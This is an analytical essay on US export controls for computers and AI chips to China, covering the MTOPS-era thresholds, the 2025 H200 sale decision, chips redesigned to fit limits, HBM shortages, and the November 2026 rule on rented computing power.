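American officials faced the same problems with high-performance computers, which they rated in millions of theoretical operations per second (MTOPS), a peak rate much like TPP. In January 1996 the government began allowing sales without a licence of computers up to 7,000 MTOPS to civilian buyers in countries such as China and Russia, and up to 2,000 MTOPS to military buyers there.

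Officials relied heavily on a Stanford University study by Goodman, Wolcott and Burkhart (1995), *Building on the Basics*. It concluded that American computers of 4,000 to 5,000 MTOPS were already too widespread to control, and that those of up to 7,000 MTOPS would be too widespread by 1997. GAO's *Export Controls* (1998), a report by the auditors of the US Congress, found no data or analysis behind these figures. The Stanford study's estimates of how many units make a model hard to track ranged from 200 to several thousand. Officials also couldn't explain how they had arrived at the 2,000 MTOPS threshold for military buyers.

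The study measured how widely American computers had spread. Foreign availability concerns what other countries' suppliers will sell. GAO assessed foreign availability and, unlike the study, concluded that the countries of concern did not have ready, unrestricted access to computers above 2,000 MTOPS. Only three Japanese companies competed with American manufacturers worldwide, and two of them reported no sales to those countries. China's own machines reached about 2,500 MTOPS, and a US official believed that Russia had never built one faster than 2,000.

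The Commerce Department replied that foreign availability was a Cold War concept that made little sense in global markets. The department had a point, since a buyer who can find a second-hand American machine doesn't need a foreign manufacturer. The same is true today of a buyer who can get smuggled Nvidia chips. But the Stanford study was also supposed to assess what the countries of concern could do with faster computers, and it didn't because the government had not collected the data.

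The new limits let some dangerous sales through. By September 1997 exporters had shipped 77 high-performance computers to China without individual licences, and another 17 had gone illegally to a Russian nuclear weapons laboratory. But the limits were soon close to covering ordinary office computers. In 1999 a desktop computer with Intel's Pentium III reached about 1,300 MTOPS (million theoretical operations per second), and Intel expected to sell chips above 5,000 the next year, according to the Arms Control Association.

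MTOPS then became an inadequate measure. By late 2000 the threshold had risen to 28,000 MTOPS, but people were linking uncontrolled computers into clusters of up to 70,000 MTOPS. Government experts and industry representatives told GAO that the measure was an outdated and invalid basis for deciding which computers needed a licence. According to GAO's *Export Controls* (2002), the government kept using it, raised the limit for countries such as China from 85,000 to 190,000 MTOPS in January 2002, 27 times the 1996 limit for civilian buyers, and again justified the increase mainly by availability.

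TPP has the same two weaknesses as MTOPS. It is a peak rate, and it applies to a single chip. Huawei's CloudMatrix shows how much computing power a buyer can get by linking weaker chips.

### The H200 decision

On 8 December 2025 President Trump announced that Nvidia could sell its H200 and AMD its MI325X to China in exchange for a 25% fee to the government, according to JD Supra, a site that republishes law firms' briefings. McGuire writes that concern that Huawei could become a viable competitor to Nvidia partly motivated the decision. Officials had reportedly considered estimates that Huawei could make "a few million" 910Cs in 2026. If that meant three million, they would equal 2.3 million H100e, whereas Epoch AI estimates 0.88 million for all Ascends that year.

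McGuire's calculation for the Council on Foreign Relations, an American think tank, was meant to show that this concern was misplaced. He deliberately favoured Huawei, assuming 800,000 chips in 2025, two million in 2026 and four million in 2027. Even so, he estimated Huawei's computing power at about 5% of Nvidia's in 2025, 4% in 2026 and 2% in 2027. His assumption for 2025, which he considered very aggressive, turned out to be about right, and his result for 2026 is close to Epoch AI's.

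His estimate of the sales' effect is less reliable because it assumes that Nvidia sells China three million H200s in 2026. The rule that followed capped shipments to China at half the volume shipped to American customers, and *Regulations and implications of selling Nvidia's H200 chips* cites a CNAS estimate that this would allow about 900,000 H200-equivalents.

The table shows how much the effect depends on that number. It counts each H200 as one H100e and takes Chinese designers' 2026 output as 1.1 million H100e. The last column assumes that this output grows between 1.6-fold (Huawei's recent rate) and 2.5-fold a year.

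| H200s sold to China in 2026 | China's new computing power that year (million H100e) | When Chinese designers alone could match it |
|---|---|---|
| None | 1.1 | 2026 |
| 900,000 | 2.0 | 2027 to 2028 |
| 3 million | 4.1 | 2028 to 2029 |

The last row matches McGuire's own dates. Under the cap, the sales would have advanced China by one to two years instead of two to three, which is still a large effect for a single decision.

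There are arguments for the sales even if Huawei is far behind. Jeffrey Kessler, who runs BIS, said in BIS's announcement that the sales would "strengthen the American technology ecosystem". Revenue from China, which made up 20% to 25% of Nvidia's revenue before the controls, helps pay for Nvidia's next chips. Developers who keep using Nvidia's chips also keep writing programs for CUDA, which makes it harder for Huawei to win them over.

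Patel and colleagues had argued against it three months before the decision. They believed China would pursue self-sufficiency whatever it could buy, so American chips would only sustain its AI companies until Chinese production caught up. They proposed that the United States allow exports of better chips only once China could ship significant volumes of a chip competitive with the best one permitted, which would apply the foreign availability test to both quality and quantity.

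BIS's explanation of its January 2026 rule justifies the change by the benefits of American leadership in AI, and mentions neither Huawei nor a finding of foreign availability. The rule limits performance and quantity, and also sets other conditions. An independent laboratory in the United States must test samples of each shipment, so chips from Taiwan enter the country first and incur a 25% import tariff, according to The Computer & Internet Lawyer's *US Commerce Department Revises License Review Policy* (2026). The exporter must also list users in China and seven other countries who will access the chips remotely. The Institute for Security and Technology's *A Changing Export Control Landscape* (2026) says the policy replaces strict exclusion with managed access, and questions whether officials can enforce it.

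It is unclear how many H200s had reached China by late 2026, but the evidence suggests few. JD Supra's *BIS Relaxes Export License Review for H200 Chips to China and Macau* expressed doubt from the start that Beijing would let Chinese companies buy them. Roy's *Nvidia H200 Chip China Export Review Process Eased by the US* (2026), published the day BIS posted the rule, noted that Sacks had said China was "rejecting" the chip. Bernstein's forecast that Nvidia would have only about 8% of the Chinese market in 2026 also suggests low sales. Three million H200s would have been nearly three-quarters of the computing power China added that year, and 900,000 would have been almost half. Bernstein probably measured revenue, but an 8% share is still hard to reconcile with either sales figure.

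### Chips redesigned to fit the threshold

A chip designer who knows an export limit can lower one restricted specification and keep the rest. The October 2022 rule covered chips that combined high arithmetic speed with fast links to other chips. Nvidia responded with the A800 and H800, which did arithmetic as fast as the A100 and H100 but exchanged data with other chips at 400 GB per second, compared with 600 for the A100 and 900 for the H100. The reduced link speed slowed large training runs somewhat but mattered much less for models that fit on a few chips.

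A year later BIS dropped the limit on links and relied on TPP and performance density, which caught both chips. Nvidia then made the H20. Its TPP of 2,368 was just under the 2,400 at which a lower tier of controls began, but its memory bandwidth of 4,000 GB per second was higher than the H100's. The H20s that China bought add only 224,000 H100e to its total, but they equal about 1.8 million H100s by memory bandwidth. Memory is often the limit when chips answer users, so officials who judged the H20 by its TPP underestimated it for that use by as much as eightfold.

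The United States blocked the H20 in April 2025 and agreed within months to allow it again. Patel and colleagues report that Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick tied the reversal to getting China to resume rare-earth shipments. Better measurement would not have changed a decision made for that reason.

Nvidia's next proposal for China, the B30A, would have had half the performance of the B300 at about half the price. Patel and colleagues point out that a buyer could make up the difference by buying twice as many. The January 2026 rule would exclude the B30A because its TPP would be about 27,000, above the limit of 21,000, but it would not exclude the H200, which has 20% more memory bandwidth.

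That rule also makes redesign much harder, partly through its limit on memory bandwidth. The rule covers only chips that were already on sale in the United States when BIS published it, and the exporter must explain any change to a chip's specifications since launch. It also caps the number of chips exported at half of American sales, so the cap for a chip designed only for China would be zero.

### Which control matters

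The usefulness of a control depends on whether it limits the scarcest input. The table estimates how much computing power China could gain if the United States and its allies loosened each kind of control. The wafer and memory quantities are illustrative, and the yields and packaging losses are the same as in the 2026 production estimates.

| Control loosened | What China could add | H100e |
|---|---|---|
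| Chipmaking machines, enough for 10,000 more wafers a month | No more chips with HBM, but up to 2.4 million more Ascend 950PRs if ordinary memory is plentiful | 0 to 1.2 million |
| HBM, 10 million more stacks | 2 million more Ascend 950DTs | 1.0 million |
| Finished chips, up to the cap | 900,000 H200s | 0.9 million |
| Rented computing power | What Chinese companies rented at the end of 2025 | 1.0 million |

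The first three rows are yearly additions and the last is a stock. Each could be about as large as the total output of all Chinese designers in 2026. But the machines might add nothing in 2026, because Huawei was short of memory rather than dies, and a new production line takes time to start. An official who looked only at SMIC's yields might tighten controls on machines and see no effect on Huawei's output of its best chips.

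The scarcest input can also change when a chip designer responds to controls. Controls on chipmaking machines matter more for the 950PR, which needs no HBM, than for the 950DT. SMIC's capacity for AI chips also depends on how many other chips it makes. Patel and colleagues note that the Chinese phone makers Oppo and Xiaomi still have processors made at TSMC, which leaves more of SMIC's lines free for Huawei.

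Timing can matter as much as the choice of control. Samsung rushed seven million HBM stacks to China before the December 2024 deadline, enough for 700,000 Ascend 910Cs, nearly as many chips as Huawei shipped in 2025. Patel and colleagues also describe distributors who later got HBM into China by mounting it on chips that didn't work. The H200 sales would have opened a legal version of the same route, because the H200 uses HBM3e, which American companies aren't allowed to sell to China by itself.

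### Rented chips and the November 2026 rule

A count of chips inside China leaves out more than a third of the computing power that Chinese companies had at the end of 2025, according to ChinaTalk's estimates. A count of Chinese-owned chips would miss this computing power too, because McGuire found no evidence of a large AI cluster outside China that a Chinese company owned and ran. ABC News' *Trump administration moves to block China from indirect access* (2026) reports that lawmakers had complained for over a year that Chinese companies could use American chips through the cloud.

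BIS issued the November 2026 rule to close this route. It lets a data centre provide Chinese companies with the equivalent of only about 760 H100s before its chips need a licence. In 90 days at 30% utilisation, 760 H100s could perform about 1.7 × 10²⁴ operations, a sixth of what Meituan's LongCat 2.0 is thought to have needed.

Morrison Foerster explains that the limit applies to linked data centres taken together, so a cloud company can't stay below it by spreading a customer's work across connected sites. Operators would need nearly 1,400 separate sites, each just under the limit, to supply the 1.03 million H100e that Chinese companies probably rented. The rule also requires licences for advanced chips going to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil, with an exception for many American-owned buyers. Data centres that were already above the limit have 90 days, until mid-February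 2027, to get a licence.

If the rule worked completely, the computing power available to Chinese companies would fall from about 2.8 million to 1.8 million H100e on the 2025 figures, without any change in what China makes, buys or smuggles. The rule may also improve the measurements, because cloud companies would have to identify their end users to the government.

The United States thus loosened sales and tightened rentals in the same year. Patel and colleagues' argument supports the opposite policy. They accept that rented chips let Chinese companies train advanced models, but argue that inspectors can check data centres in Malaysia more easily than in China, and that the United States can cut off access to rented chips but can't take back an H200 after it is sold.

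### The cost of error in each direction

Officials who overestimate Huawei's chip output will approve sales that matter more than they think. If Huawei really had made three million 910Cs in 2026, 900,000 H200s would have added about 40% to the computing power of that year's output. Given what Huawei actually made, they would have doubled it. The buyers would have had the extra computing power for years.

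Officials who underestimate Huawei may keep a control that no longer limits anything. Nvidia then loses sales, while Huawei gains customers whose complaints help it improve its software. Officials may also neglect the inputs Huawei still needs from abroad. An official who believed Huawei could make only 200,000 chips in 2025, a quarter of what it shipped, would have had little reason to look for smuggled memory.

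Some people argue that keeping the controls is safer when in doubt, because a government can lift a control within weeks but can't recall chips. Others reply that customers who have moved their programs to Huawei's software may not come back to Nvidia. That objection is weaker now that Huawei's Ascend 950 supports CUDA's style of programming, which makes it easier to leave Nvidia but probably also easier to return.

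Many errors wouldn't change the decision. Nvidia's lead over Huawei in yearly computing power could be anywhere from 17-fold to 52-fold, and anywhere in that range Huawei is far from able to supply China's AI companies. An official deciding on the H200 needed to know only whether Huawei could make a few million good chips or far fewer, and the estimate that officials reportedly used got this wrong.

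### What a lag shows about the controls

McGuire cites Huawei's lag as evidence that the controls are working. The lag alone can't show this, because Huawei could also trail for other reasons, such as Nvidia's long head start in software and its unusually fast chip improvements since 2022.

Huawei's chips lost their on-paper lead over Nvidia's between 2019 and 2022. The October 2022 ban on selling advanced chips to China came too late to explain this, but Huawei had lost legal access to TSMC in 2020. Biren shows the effect of losing TSMC more clearly, because it had already designed a chip to match the H100 when it lost access to TSMC's wafers.

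The 2026 gap can be roughly divided into the part due to the HBM shortage and the part due to everything else. Patel and colleagues thought Huawei could make five million 910Cs with enough HBM. Those would equal 3.8 million H100e, about 4.3 times what Huawei produced. On that estimate, the HBM shortage explains a factor of about 4.3 in Nvidia's 26-fold lead, and everything else explains a factor of about six. The factor of six includes the effects of other controls, such as the ban on EUV machines, so it doesn't measure how far Huawei would trail without any controls. The HBM factor may be too high, since nobody knows whether Huawei could have sold five million 910Cs if Chinese companies had also been free to buy Nvidia's best chips.

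Progress in China doesn't show that the controls failed, either. They were meant to slow China down, so China can still advance even if they work. SMIC's N+3 process and Huawei's 1.5 million chips are evidence against the controls only if China would have done no better without them.

People who think the controls backfire usually mean that they speed up China's replacement of American products with domestic ones. *How US export curbs are forcing China to redesign its AI chip* (Cao, 2026) describes Chinese chipmakers under sustained controls trying to build a domestic chip supply that can support the country's leading AI models. Patel and colleagues answer that China's drive for self-sufficiency is older than the controls. Both can be partly right, because bans on finished chips give Chinese companies a reason to buy from Huawei, while bans on chipmaking machines and memory limit what Huawei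 can make for them.

Phone processors offer some evidence for Cao's view. Huawei lost access to TSMC and moved its phone chips to SMIC. Oppo and Xiaomi, also Chinese companies, kept their access and stayed with TSMC. Huawei evidently switched because it was cut off. The comparison is weaker evidence about AI chips, where Beijing presses companies to buy domestic products.

The timing of investment is harder to interpret. Huawei's spending on chipmaking equipment rose sharply after 2022, which fits a reaction to the October 2022 controls. But the state fund that invested $2 billion in CXMT started in May 2024, seven months before the HBM controls. The threat of blacklisting also led CXMT to stockpile years' worth of tools in 2024, though the United States had not blacklisted it by September 2025.

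The best evidence would come from companies that are free to choose their chips. ByteDance, which can't buy Nvidia's best chips in China, rents them abroad from Oracle and Google. Its use of Huawei's chips at home therefore probably reflects the controls and Beijing's pressure more than a preference for Huawei. If Chinese companies had bought many H200s when the United States allowed it, that would have suggested that they were switching to Chinese chips mostly because of the bans. Beijing's apparent refusal of the H200s suggests that its push for Chinese chips would now continue without the bans, though the controls may have helped to create it.

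It is too early to tell how much the HBM controls have slowed CXMT. The company got within a couple of years of the leading makers in DDR5, the ordinary memory used in computers, while it could still buy most foreign tools. If its lag in HBM is no larger than that by 2028, the controls will have done little to slow it. If the lag is much larger, the controls are the most likely reason, although HBM is also harder to make.
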